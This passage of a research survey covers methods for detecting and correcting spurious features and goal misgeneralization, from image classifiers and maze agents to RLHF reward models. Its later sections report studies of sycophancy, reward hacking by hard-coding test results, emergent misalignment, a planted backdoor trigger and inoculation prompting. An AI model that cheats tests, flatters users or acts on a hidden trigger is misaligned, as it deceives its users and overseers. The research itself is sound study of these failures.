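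DivDis depends less on group labels for choosing its settings than the methods based on mistakes do. On the original Waterbirds, it reached 85.6% with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy and 81.0% with settings chosen by average accuracy. On CelebA, it reached only 55.0% either way, which is better than Just Train Twice without group labels (40.6%) but far below Just Train Twice with them (81.1%).

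The final choice between heads can only succeed if one of them has learned the intended feature. If there are many spurious features, two heads could each learn a different one, and using a few labels to choose between them would only find the less harmful one. More heads reduce this risk. In a simple two-dimensional problem, 20 heads covered the whole range of straight-line rules that fit the data, but the range of rules that fit a set of photographs or game levels is far larger.

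### Inspecting the trained model

A developer can also let a model learn its shortcut, find out what the shortcut is, and then apply a named-feature method. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is one tool for finding shortcuts in image classifiers. It produces a heatmap for every image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer, and then groups similar heatmaps into clusters. A person decides which clusters show a shortcut and labels all the images in a cluster at once. When half of the zeros in a set of digits were red, SpRAy produced two clearly separate clusters, one for zeros that the classifier recognized by colour and one for zeros it recognized by shape.

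The reproducibility study tested correction methods such as group DRO and last-layer retraining with both true group labels and labels from SpRAy. It found that SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and with very rare groups. A cluster of eight images, for example, is easy to overlook. This is a serious weakness because the labels matter most for rare groups.

The most consistent method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no group labels. An image generator changes a picture just enough to reverse the classifier's answer, and a teacher, who may be a human expert, judges whether the right answer has changed too. If a classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark became more visible, the teacher labels the new picture "not smiling" and it is added to the training set. Because the method creates exceptions to the spurious correlation, it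 can work even when the training data contain none. Sidney Bender co-wrote the study and also helped develop this method, so a comparison by other researchers would be valuable.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the whole sequence for classifiers of text:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
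2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go along with a particular label in one part of the data and do so again in another.
3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label drops, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
4. The code for the confirmed patterns divides the training examples into groups, which a named-feature method can then use.

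The third step matters because a model may not rely on a pattern in its data. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in MultiNLI, the set of sentence pairs, and tested classifiers based on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on one of the strongest, in which the first sentence contains a word like "always" and the second a word like "never". That pattern multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten.

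On CivilComments, the language model proposed patterns covering six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler search for words that predict toxicity returned ten insults and none of the groups. Last-layer retraining with the discovered patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-made group labels.

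These results are good evidence that discovery and correction can work without new human labels. They are weaker evidence about features that nobody has thought of, because researchers had already described the main shortcuts in MultiNLI and CivilComments, and the language model's training data may have included those descriptions.

UNMASK does not contradict the impossibility result, because it uses more than inputs and labels. An intervention can show that a classifier relies on a feature, but knowledge of the task is needed to tell whether it should. The language models use their general understanding of the task to judge which patterns are irrelevant and whether an edit has preserved the right answer. These judgements are usually right, and in a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the original label.

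Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two stages to RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse answers for testing reward models. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, so a spurious feature in such data could become a proxy goal. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals were a near-perfect sign of the preferred answer. Other parts had patterns in length and formatting. The experiment included no reward model, so it is unknown whether any model would learn these patterns.

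The search can only find patterns that fit into a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. In one part of RewardBench2, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the data contained no shortcuts or only ones that their rules could not express. The search also depends on which patterns a language model proposes. It could easily miss one like the green channel that the Maze II agents relied on, even though that would be simple to write as code.

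## Have these methods been tested on agents that learn goals?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that label one input at a time. An agent's choices also affect which situations it meets next, so it needs features that predict future reward as well as present reward. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. Predicting later rewards also requires knowing how fast both are changing.

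### New backgrounds and camera angles

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method of Peters and colleagues to such tasks. Its algorithm looks for the variables that predict the reward in the same way in every environment, then for the variables that predict those, and continues until it finds no more. Images don't come divided into variables, so for images a network learns to compress each one into a short code that predicts the reward and what happens next. A second network is trained to identify the image's environment from the code, and the first is penalized when the second succeeds.

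They assume that environments differ only in ways that don't affect the reward. Their example is a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen with new wallpaper. They ran four tests:

| Spurious feature | Training environments | Test environments | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable with no influence on the others | Three, with different noise | The variable set to new values | Error in predicting the next state |
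| Background colour | Two colours | Two new colours | Error in predicting the next state |
| Camera angle | Two angles | A new angle | Error in predicting an expert's actions |
| Extra inputs that are multiples of the true state | Multiples of 1 and 2 | A multiple of 3 | Gap in return between training and test |

The method did better than training on pooled data in all four tests. In the last test, the researchers added noise to the true state but not to the extra inputs, which encouraged reliance on the extra inputs, much as wrong labels encourage reliance on color in Colored MNIST. They also tried IRM on the background and extra-input tests, where it did worse than their method, and they found it very sensitive to tuning.

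These tests measure a loss of capability. An agent confused by a new camera angle runs badly, and nobody checked whether any failing agent was competently pursuing a different goal. The second network could even make the intended goal harder to learn. If two sets of CoinRun levels differed in where the coin was, the coin's position would reveal which set a level came from, so the penalty would push the code to omit that position. The need to predict reward would push the code to keep it, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

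*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applies IRM's condition to behaviour by looking for features on which the same rule for choosing actions is optimal in every training environment. Agents trained this way did significantly better in new conditions than conventionally trained agents on a control problem, in grid worlds, and in a task where a robot opens doors with varying physical properties. The door task again tests skill, since the robot's aim is never in doubt.

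### Rewards learned from several experts

An agent can also acquire a wrong goal from a reward function that an algorithm has learned. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and many different functions usually fit. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, point out that an algorithm that pools demonstrations from several experts can mistake one expert's habits for part of the task. They therefore treat each expert as an environment and add the penalty from IRMv1. In the simplest version of their method, the penalty for expert $e$ is

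$$D_e = \big\| \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert } e}[\varphi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi(\xi)] \big\|^2$$

where $\xi$ is a path through the environment and $\varphi$ gives its features. The penalty is small if the paths that the learned reward favours have, on average, the same features as that expert's paths. Keeping it small for all the experts at once discourages features on which they differ.

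In a small grid world, three groups of experts took different routes between opposite corners, and one route was far more common than the others. The standard method overfitted to these demonstrations and partly failed to recover a meaningful reward. With the penalty, the recovered reward reflected all the routes.

Ovinnikov and colleagues then learned rewards for five simulated robots. They changed the physics, such as the robot's mass or the ground's friction, and trained new agents from scratch on the learned rewards. When they varied body mass, the penalty improved the true score of three robots over a wide range of changes and did not lower it for the other two. They chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot and reported the best results, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

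This experiment is closer to a test of goal learning, because an agent trained on a reward for going right will go right. But the researchers measured only the true score, and a low score could mean either that the robot fell over or that it competently did the wrong thing. The method also needs experts who differ in the spurious feature. If every demonstration ends at a coin on the right, all the experts go right, so the penalty does not discourage a reward for going right.

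### Average return and worst-case regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests wrong goals directly. It starts by sorting levels according to whether they can tell two goals apart. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the average return that a policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$ under the intended goal. The policy's regret in that level is the gap between this and the best possible return:

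$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than a constant $C$ on the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never discourages the agent from pursuing the proxy. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing for the proxy "go to the corner". Moving the cheese elsewhere usually makes the level distinguishing, but not if the only path to the corner runs through the cheese.

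Ordinary reinforcement learning draws levels from a fixed mix and maximizes the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the optimum. Real training never finds the exact optimum. If it may stop at any agent whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then it may stop at the proxy agent.

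If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, for example, an agent could earn nothing in the distinguishing levels and still come within 0.001 of the best average. If all the levels it later meets are distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, it can lose more than half of the maximum return. The theorem shows that training could produce such an agent, but whether it does depends on which solutions the network tends to learn first.

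Minimax regret training replaces the fixed mix with an adversary, a procedure that selects the levels on which the current agent has the most regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is any mix of the available levels. If an agent pursues the proxy and neglects the intended goal, the adversary can select only distinguishing levels, however rare they were in the original mix, and the agent's regret exceeds $C$. An agent that always pursues the intended goal optimally has no regret in any level, so the minimum is zero. Any agent within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on whatever mix of these levels it meets later. This result does not depend on the share $\alpha$, and nobody has to identify the proxy, because computing regret requires only the intended reward.

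The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can select, so if the game contains nothing but yellow coins, an agent may still learn to pursue yellow things. If the adversary finds levels that are only close to the worst, the bound loosens in proportion. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole level. When it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound loosens by that amount.

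Unavoidable regret can also stall training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once an agent has reached its lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary will only choose levels where regret cannot fall further. The adversary might then keep choosing mazes where the cheese is hidden and skip those where it is visible but in an unusual place, because the agent has less regret there, even though it could still improve.

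An adversary that minimized the agent's return would do much worse. It could choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese, so no agent could earn any return or learn anything. When the researchers tried this, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the selected levels for most training mixes, and the agents failed even in ordinary levels. Group DRO has a similar weakness with mislabelled images. Maximizing regret avoids unsolvable levels in principle, because their best possible return is zero, so their regret is also zero.

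### Three grid worlds

The researchers built simplified versions of the games that Langosco and colleagues had used. In each, a mouse moves through a randomly generated maze:

| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests |
| Proxy goal | Reach the top left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys |
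| Ordinary level | Cheese in the corner | Cheese and dish together | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing level | Cheese anywhere | Cheese and dish apart | 10 keys, 3 chests |
| Share at which ordinary training worked | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. At the lowest share, an ordinary training run of 200 million steps would contain about 1.6 million levels, only about 16 of them distinguishing.

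They also checked that agents with low scores had learned the wrong goal and not just failed. These agents did well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than there were chests to open. The invariance studies did not include this check.

Ordinary training needed more counterexamples in the two worlds with a threshold of about 10% than in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels had made a large difference. Training for longer helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps, as expected if longer training brings the agent closer to the optimum. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, ordinary training was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

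The researchers tested two adversaries. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly draws new levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, so it can produce many variants of one useful level. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

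Both adversaries require a value for the best possible return in a level, which is normally unknown. One version of the experiments used the highest return any agent had achieved in that level during training. Another used an oracle, a program that solved each maze exactly.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training mix, and some worked at lower shares. Ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero. Replay without the oracle was the least robust regret-based method overall. As the theory predicts, the adversaries picked distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the training mix. Regret-based training took roughly twice as long as ordinary training for the same number of learning steps.

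The researchers tested the agents on one maze from Cheese in the Corner, moving the cheese to each of 122 places. Agents trained with the more advanced methods found it in more of these places, but some agents that did well overall still missed it in a few.

In another experiment, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner. Ordinary training failed for every size of region, just as the Maze I agents had kept relying on location when the cheese moved only slightly. The regret-based methods sometimes produced agents that could find cheese anywhere, so an adversary can apparently make such weak counterexamples more effective, although not reliably.

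In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input consists of several grids, each showing one kind of object. The researchers made the proxy easier to learn by showing the dish in six grids and the cheese in only one. When the dish also had just one grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares. Adding dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This supports Langosco and colleagues' view that agents prefer proxies that are easy to detect.

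### Regret that nobody can measure

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL without the oracle did worse than ordinary training and selected distinguishing levels no more often than they occurred. This happened because the adversary estimated regret from returns that agents had already achieved. Suppose the best possible result in a level is three opened chests, but an agent busy collecting keys has never opened more than one. The adversary then compares one chest with one chest and estimates a regret of zero, when the true figure is two. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so agents rarely open several by chance. Making variants then became a handicap for ACCEL, because it filled the store with variants of the wrong levels.

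This is a serious problem for the method, since an agent with a firmly established proxy goal may never stumble on the better outcome that would expose it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, criticize such estimates for the same reason. They propose to use the predictions of the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward:

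$$\text{regret} \ \ge \ \max_t \Big[ \gamma^t V(s_t) + \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k r_k \Big] - V(s_0)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation after $t$ moves, $V(s_t)$ is the return the agent can expect from there, $r_k$ is the reward for move $k$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose an agent can expect a return of 2 at the start of a level, but by chance reaches a situation from which it can expect 7. Ignoring the discount, a better agent could repeat those moves and earn at least 7, so the regret is at least 5. This estimate works even if the agent doesn't go on to earn the 7.

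Mead and colleagues found that this estimate made every regret-based method they tested more effective. Their motivating example is a maze where a door sometimes blocks the way to the goal, and the agent must first fetch a key. They tested how skilled agents became, not whether agents learned proxy goals. Two features of their method could cause problems if an agent learned a proxy goal.

The inequality holds for the true expected return, but in practice the method uses the critic's estimates. In CoinRun, these estimates rose near the end wall and hardly responded to the coin, so an agent that wandered close to a coin would not raise the estimated regret. The method also sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, because overconfident critics can give impossible levels a high score. An agent that always heads for the corner may never reach the cheese in the mazes that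 would correct it, so those mazes would score zero. Agents act somewhat randomly during training, which makes this less likely in small mazes than in large ones.

### When no training level separates the goals

When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, replay could not help, because it only selects from levels that the mix produces. The version of ACCEL from the main experiments failed for the same reason. The researchers then added edits that move the cheese to a random place or swap the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization.

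*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that some such change is necessary. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, some agent skilfully pursues the wrong goal everywhere and is still optimal for the right goal throughout training. A training procedure that may return any capable agent that is optimal in training could return this one.

The regret method therefore depends on two assumptions, which the researchers state. Developers must be able to train the agent on the distinguishing levels the adversary finds, for instance in a simulator, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The reward is easy to get right in a maze, because the program records where the cheese is. If the reward comes from human ratings or a learned model, it is most likely to be wrong in rare situations, which are the ones the adversary searches for. The method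 could then train the agent thoroughly on mistakes in the reward.

The adversary never received the proxy goal or a list of distinguishing levels. But the researchers knew the proxy when they designed the worlds, and they chose edits that would or would not break it. A developer who didn't know the proxy could still allow edits that move every object in the game, including the cheese, without suspecting that corners mattered. This would not help with a feature that no edit can change, such as the cheese's colour.

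### One bit of human feedback

Another approach to the original CoinRun problem is to work out several possible rewards and ask a person which one is meant. *CoinRun*, the paper named after the game, tests this with an algorithm called ACE. ACE belongs to the same family as Lee and colleagues' method, which trains several predictors and then chooses between them.

The researchers first trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each. It received no reward information in these 50 levels. ACE compared the images with training situations that had or had not earned a reward, and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

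A "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two candidate reward functions collected the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 test levels. In another version, a person chose between the candidates after looking at one typical high-reward image for each. After 100,000 further training steps on the chosen reward function, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the end wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

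The person only had to recognize the right goal when shown it, but the designers needed to know that the coin's position was the problem. They knew this from earlier work, and they gave ACE unlabelled levels in which the position varied.

Two candidates were also enough because the test involved only two goals. If ACE had proposed the end of the level and the wall beside it, the person could not have chosen the right goal. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it generates candidates or how often they include the right goal.

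### Asking a language model what could go wrong

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to name the suspicious feature. They trained a maze agent with the cheese in a region around the upper right corner and paused after two-thirds of training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and 300 records of the agent's behaviour, and asked how the setup might prevent the agent from learning the right goal. In 80% of queries, it identified that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

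The researchers could have continued training in mazes with the cheese anywhere. They assumed instead that no reward would be available in such mazes, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and record what it does.
2. Show GPT-4 Turbo pairs of these records and ask which it prefers.
3. Train a reward model on its 1,800 comparisons.
4. Finish the agent's training in the original mazes, using the reward model.

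GPT-4 Turbo chose the second record in a pair 56% of the time, so each pair was presented in both orders and the answers were averaged. The model could not reliably solve the mazes itself, but its preferences were still useful. The new agents did better than ordinary ones at seven region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. They did no better at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner.

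The language model had identified the right problem, but the correction still failed at size 1 because the last stage of training took place in the original mazes, where at that size the cheese is always in the corner. The reward model may well have learned to penalize an agent for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, but this stage contained no levels where that penalty could apply.

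The identification is weaker evidence than the 80% suggests. The prompt stated that the concern was goal generalization, and accounts of this maze experiment were already public, so they may have been in the model's training data. The model also named other possible flaws, which the researchers were able to set aside because they already knew which one mattered. A developer with a new task would have to investigate them all. Current language models would probably be better at naming plausible problems, but developers would still have to sort through their suggestions.

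Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They first checked that their agents' preferences were consistent enough to predict. They gave each object a score, and for about 90% of the pairs not used to set the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. They then built a simple model with a few numbers for how much an agent values certain features, and simulated how training would change those numbers. The model predicted the agents' choices well, even for types of training it had not been fitted to. But the researchers described every object by its colour and shape, so the model could not anticipate a preference for anything else.

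They found that agents learned to value a second training target's new feature much less if that target shared a feature with the first. Similarly, when a correction comes late in training, an agent that already relies on the corner may have little reason to learn about cheese if going to the corner still usually works. This might be one reason the language model's feedback was less useful for small regions.

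### Asking for help

A developer could also accept that the agent may have learned a wrong goal and let it hand over control in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent in the ordinary levels and another, the expert, in levels with randomly placed coins. The ordinary agent then played the random-coin levels, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

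They first had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty and set the thresholds using only its behaviour in ordinary levels. Help improved the agent's results even when it asked rarely, and the five measures worked about equally well. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall at the right-hand end, where the coin should have been. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only important difference from its training.

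One would expect this from a competent agent with a wrong goal. An agent that has learned to go right will confidently keep going right when it sees a coin halfway through the level. It becomes uncertain only when it has reached its goal and the level does not end. Uncertainty about actions is therefore a poor warning sign for goal misgeneralization, even if it works well for ordinary incompetence.

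Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal observations look like and flags unusual ones. It did better when it received the agent's internal representation of the scene than when it received the raw image, in which the coin is only a few pixels. But it still did no better than having the agent ask an expert for help at random moments, and the methods based on uncertainty did significantly worse than random requests. Random requests probably work because some come early, so the expert can steer the agent to the coin before it runs past.

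To find out how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two more systems on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than random requests. The system given the raw image asked in 11.4% of moments when a coin was visible and never when it was not. The system given the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of moments with a visible coin and 13.4% of moments without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay in these levels, which suggests that the agent's representation contained no information about the coin.

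The maze network that Mini and colleagues examined represented the cheese's position even when the agent ignored the cheese. During training, the cheese had moved around within a region, whereas the CoinRun coin had always been in the same place. An agent may need to see the target vary before it represents the target at all. If so, methods that monitor or retrain an existing network will be weakest when the training levels contained no exceptions to the spurious pattern.

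The rules for asking the expert required no knowledge of the proxy, but the expert had to learn the intended goal, which it did on levels with moved coins. In practice, a human supervisor could replace the expert, though this would take up the supervisor's time.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended this work to 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and robot tasks. It compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a system trained on the test conditions.

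Choosing between the methods raises the model selection problem again, since neither the expert nor the new conditions are available during training. Danesh and colleagues simulate both by using the trained agent as the expert and a weaker copy, trained on fewer levels, as the agent that needs help. To decide how weak to make the copy, they need to know roughly how badly the real agent will do in the new conditions. Their simulation worked well in these environments, but the weaker copy fails because it lacks skill, so a rule chosen to catch its failures could easily miss an agent that runs confidently past the coin.

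## What do language models show?

In CoinRun, the program that awards points can detect without error whether the agent has reached the coin. Nobody can write a program that identifies helpful answers as reliably, so developers of language models usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model may itself rely on a spurious feature, so RLHF can go wrong before the language model starts training.

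### From annotators' choices to a habit

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another AI system has marked the better one. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that the first answer wins:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. This is ordinary training (ERM), so any feature that is more common in the winning answers can raise the score, whether or not it is the reason they won. The language model $\pi$ then learns to maximize

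$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term measures how far the model has moved from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. If a reward model learns exactly this tendency, a list adds $\log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64$ to an answer's score. Between answers that are otherwise equally good, the best language model for the objective above multiplies its original odds of using a list by $e^{0.64/\beta}$. A moderate preference among annotators can therefore lead the model to use lists almost always. If it used lists half the time before, it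 will use them 78% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and over 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

When a reward model generalizes wrongly from a spurious feature, the language model learns correctly from a faulty reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies excessive agreement with the user and notes that earlier evidence that it grows during RLHF is mostly observational. It is often unclear whether the reward model, the training algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

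### What reward models respond to

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models by changing one feature at a time. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote each result to reverse the change, so that both versions in a pair contained the side effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed more than 50% of the time for jargon and for vagueness.

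The features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Imbalances in the training data only partly explain this difference. For example, when only one answer had jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a small preference compared with the size of the disagreement.

Reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people, who did so in about 50% of cases. Commercial language models used as judges favoured them in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, so replacing human annotators with such judges could make sycophancy worse.

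A year later, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard benchmark. They generated a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong answer to each of a set of school maths problems. An older reward model favoured wordiness. The developers of several newer models had identified this preference and curated the training data to remove it, but they overcorrected. Their models penalized wordiness and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

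Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also found that the models responded to the order in which answers appeared and to how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. They say nobody had described either bias in reward models before. As with watermarks in photographs, researchers had worked on the familiar shortcuts for years without noticing others.

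### Correcting a listed feature

The reward model is a natural place for a named-feature method. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by a feature that the developer has chosen, such as length, and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of the reward model's outputs for answers in bin $m$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are the same. A second, conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

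They tested both versions on a phrase planted in the training data. The preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the training pairs, and the rejected answer did in the other 20%. They trained a language model with each reward model and drew 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional version to 19.78%.

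The conditional version might do better because the phrase is more common among good answers in these data, so even a perfect reward model would give answers with the phrase higher scores on average. The plain penalty would penalize a perfect model for that difference, while the conditional version avoids this by comparing good answers only with other good ones. But on film reviews that mentioned music, the conditional version lowered the final model's accuracy from 74.0% to 55.7%, while the plain version raised it to 88.4%.

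The sycophancy test is also narrow. The user in the prompt template proposes the correct answer, so the reply "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, which is easier than stopping a model from endorsing a user's mistakes.

A developer can also make the correction after training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does this for five listed features of style, including length and the number of paragraphs. Fein and colleagues use concept erasure, which removes the direction for a feature from the reward model's internal representation. To find the direction for hedging, for instance, they compare the same answers with and without an expression of doubt. The method reduced the biases for length, uncertainty and position without significantly lowering general accuracy, but it did not work well for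 sycophancy or for sensitivity to a model's style. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features are entangled with real signs of quality and with one another, so removing one direction may only redirect the bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead used counterfactual augmentation, adding pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, a modest gain given that the method trains directly on all five named features.

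Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies erasure during the training of the language model itself. According to Fein and colleagues, the method finds directions with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features, and removes the chosen ones to steer fine-tuning away from misaligned behaviour. The developer doesn't have to change the data or describe the problem beforehand, but a person or an automated system still has to judge which directions represent an unwanted concept. This judgement is made after inspecting the network's internal activity, whereas Wang and colleagues' method requires the feature's value for every answer before training starts.

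### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the developer includes an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then removes it when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Normal fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

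The closest test to the image experiments comes from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method at the same time under the same name. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were all rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated lower. The test data reversed the pattern. When the training prompts said that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings, the model did much better in the test, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse. The developer had to name the right feature, and more specific descriptions worked better.

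In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on programming answers that cheat by hard-coding the result of a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tested, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before this training. It had apparently learned useful things about code from the examples without learning to cheat.

The recommended way to choose a prompt is to measure, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour. This strength correlated with how well the prompt worked at 0.90 in the restaurant test, but at only 0.57 in two other settings. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

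Wichers and colleagues state that someone must know the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. The results of Tan and colleagues loosen this requirement somewhat. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, becomes hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations. The same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three data sets. One of them contained only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, which few people would have suspected of causing harm.

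They also planted a backdoor in a model, so that a special string of characters made it misbehave. An inoculation prompt could block the backdoor by mentioning "an unusual token", without giving the string or identifying which examples contained it. Prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective. A general description of the trigger can therefore be enough, but the developer still needs to suspect a backdoor.

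Even an accurate description may be useless if the model cannot act on it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, as expected, inoculation prompts did little to elicit traits that were chosen because prompting could not elicit them. A proxy goal like the green channel in Maze II might well be similarly hard to elicit by prompting.

The inoculated trait can also still be elicited. In one set of experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers in 6% of cases, compared with 11% without inoculation, and some harmless-looking instructions raised the rate. A different inoculation prompt completely stopped models from identifying as Hitler under normal conditions, but they identified as Hitler 90% of the time when that prompt was put back.

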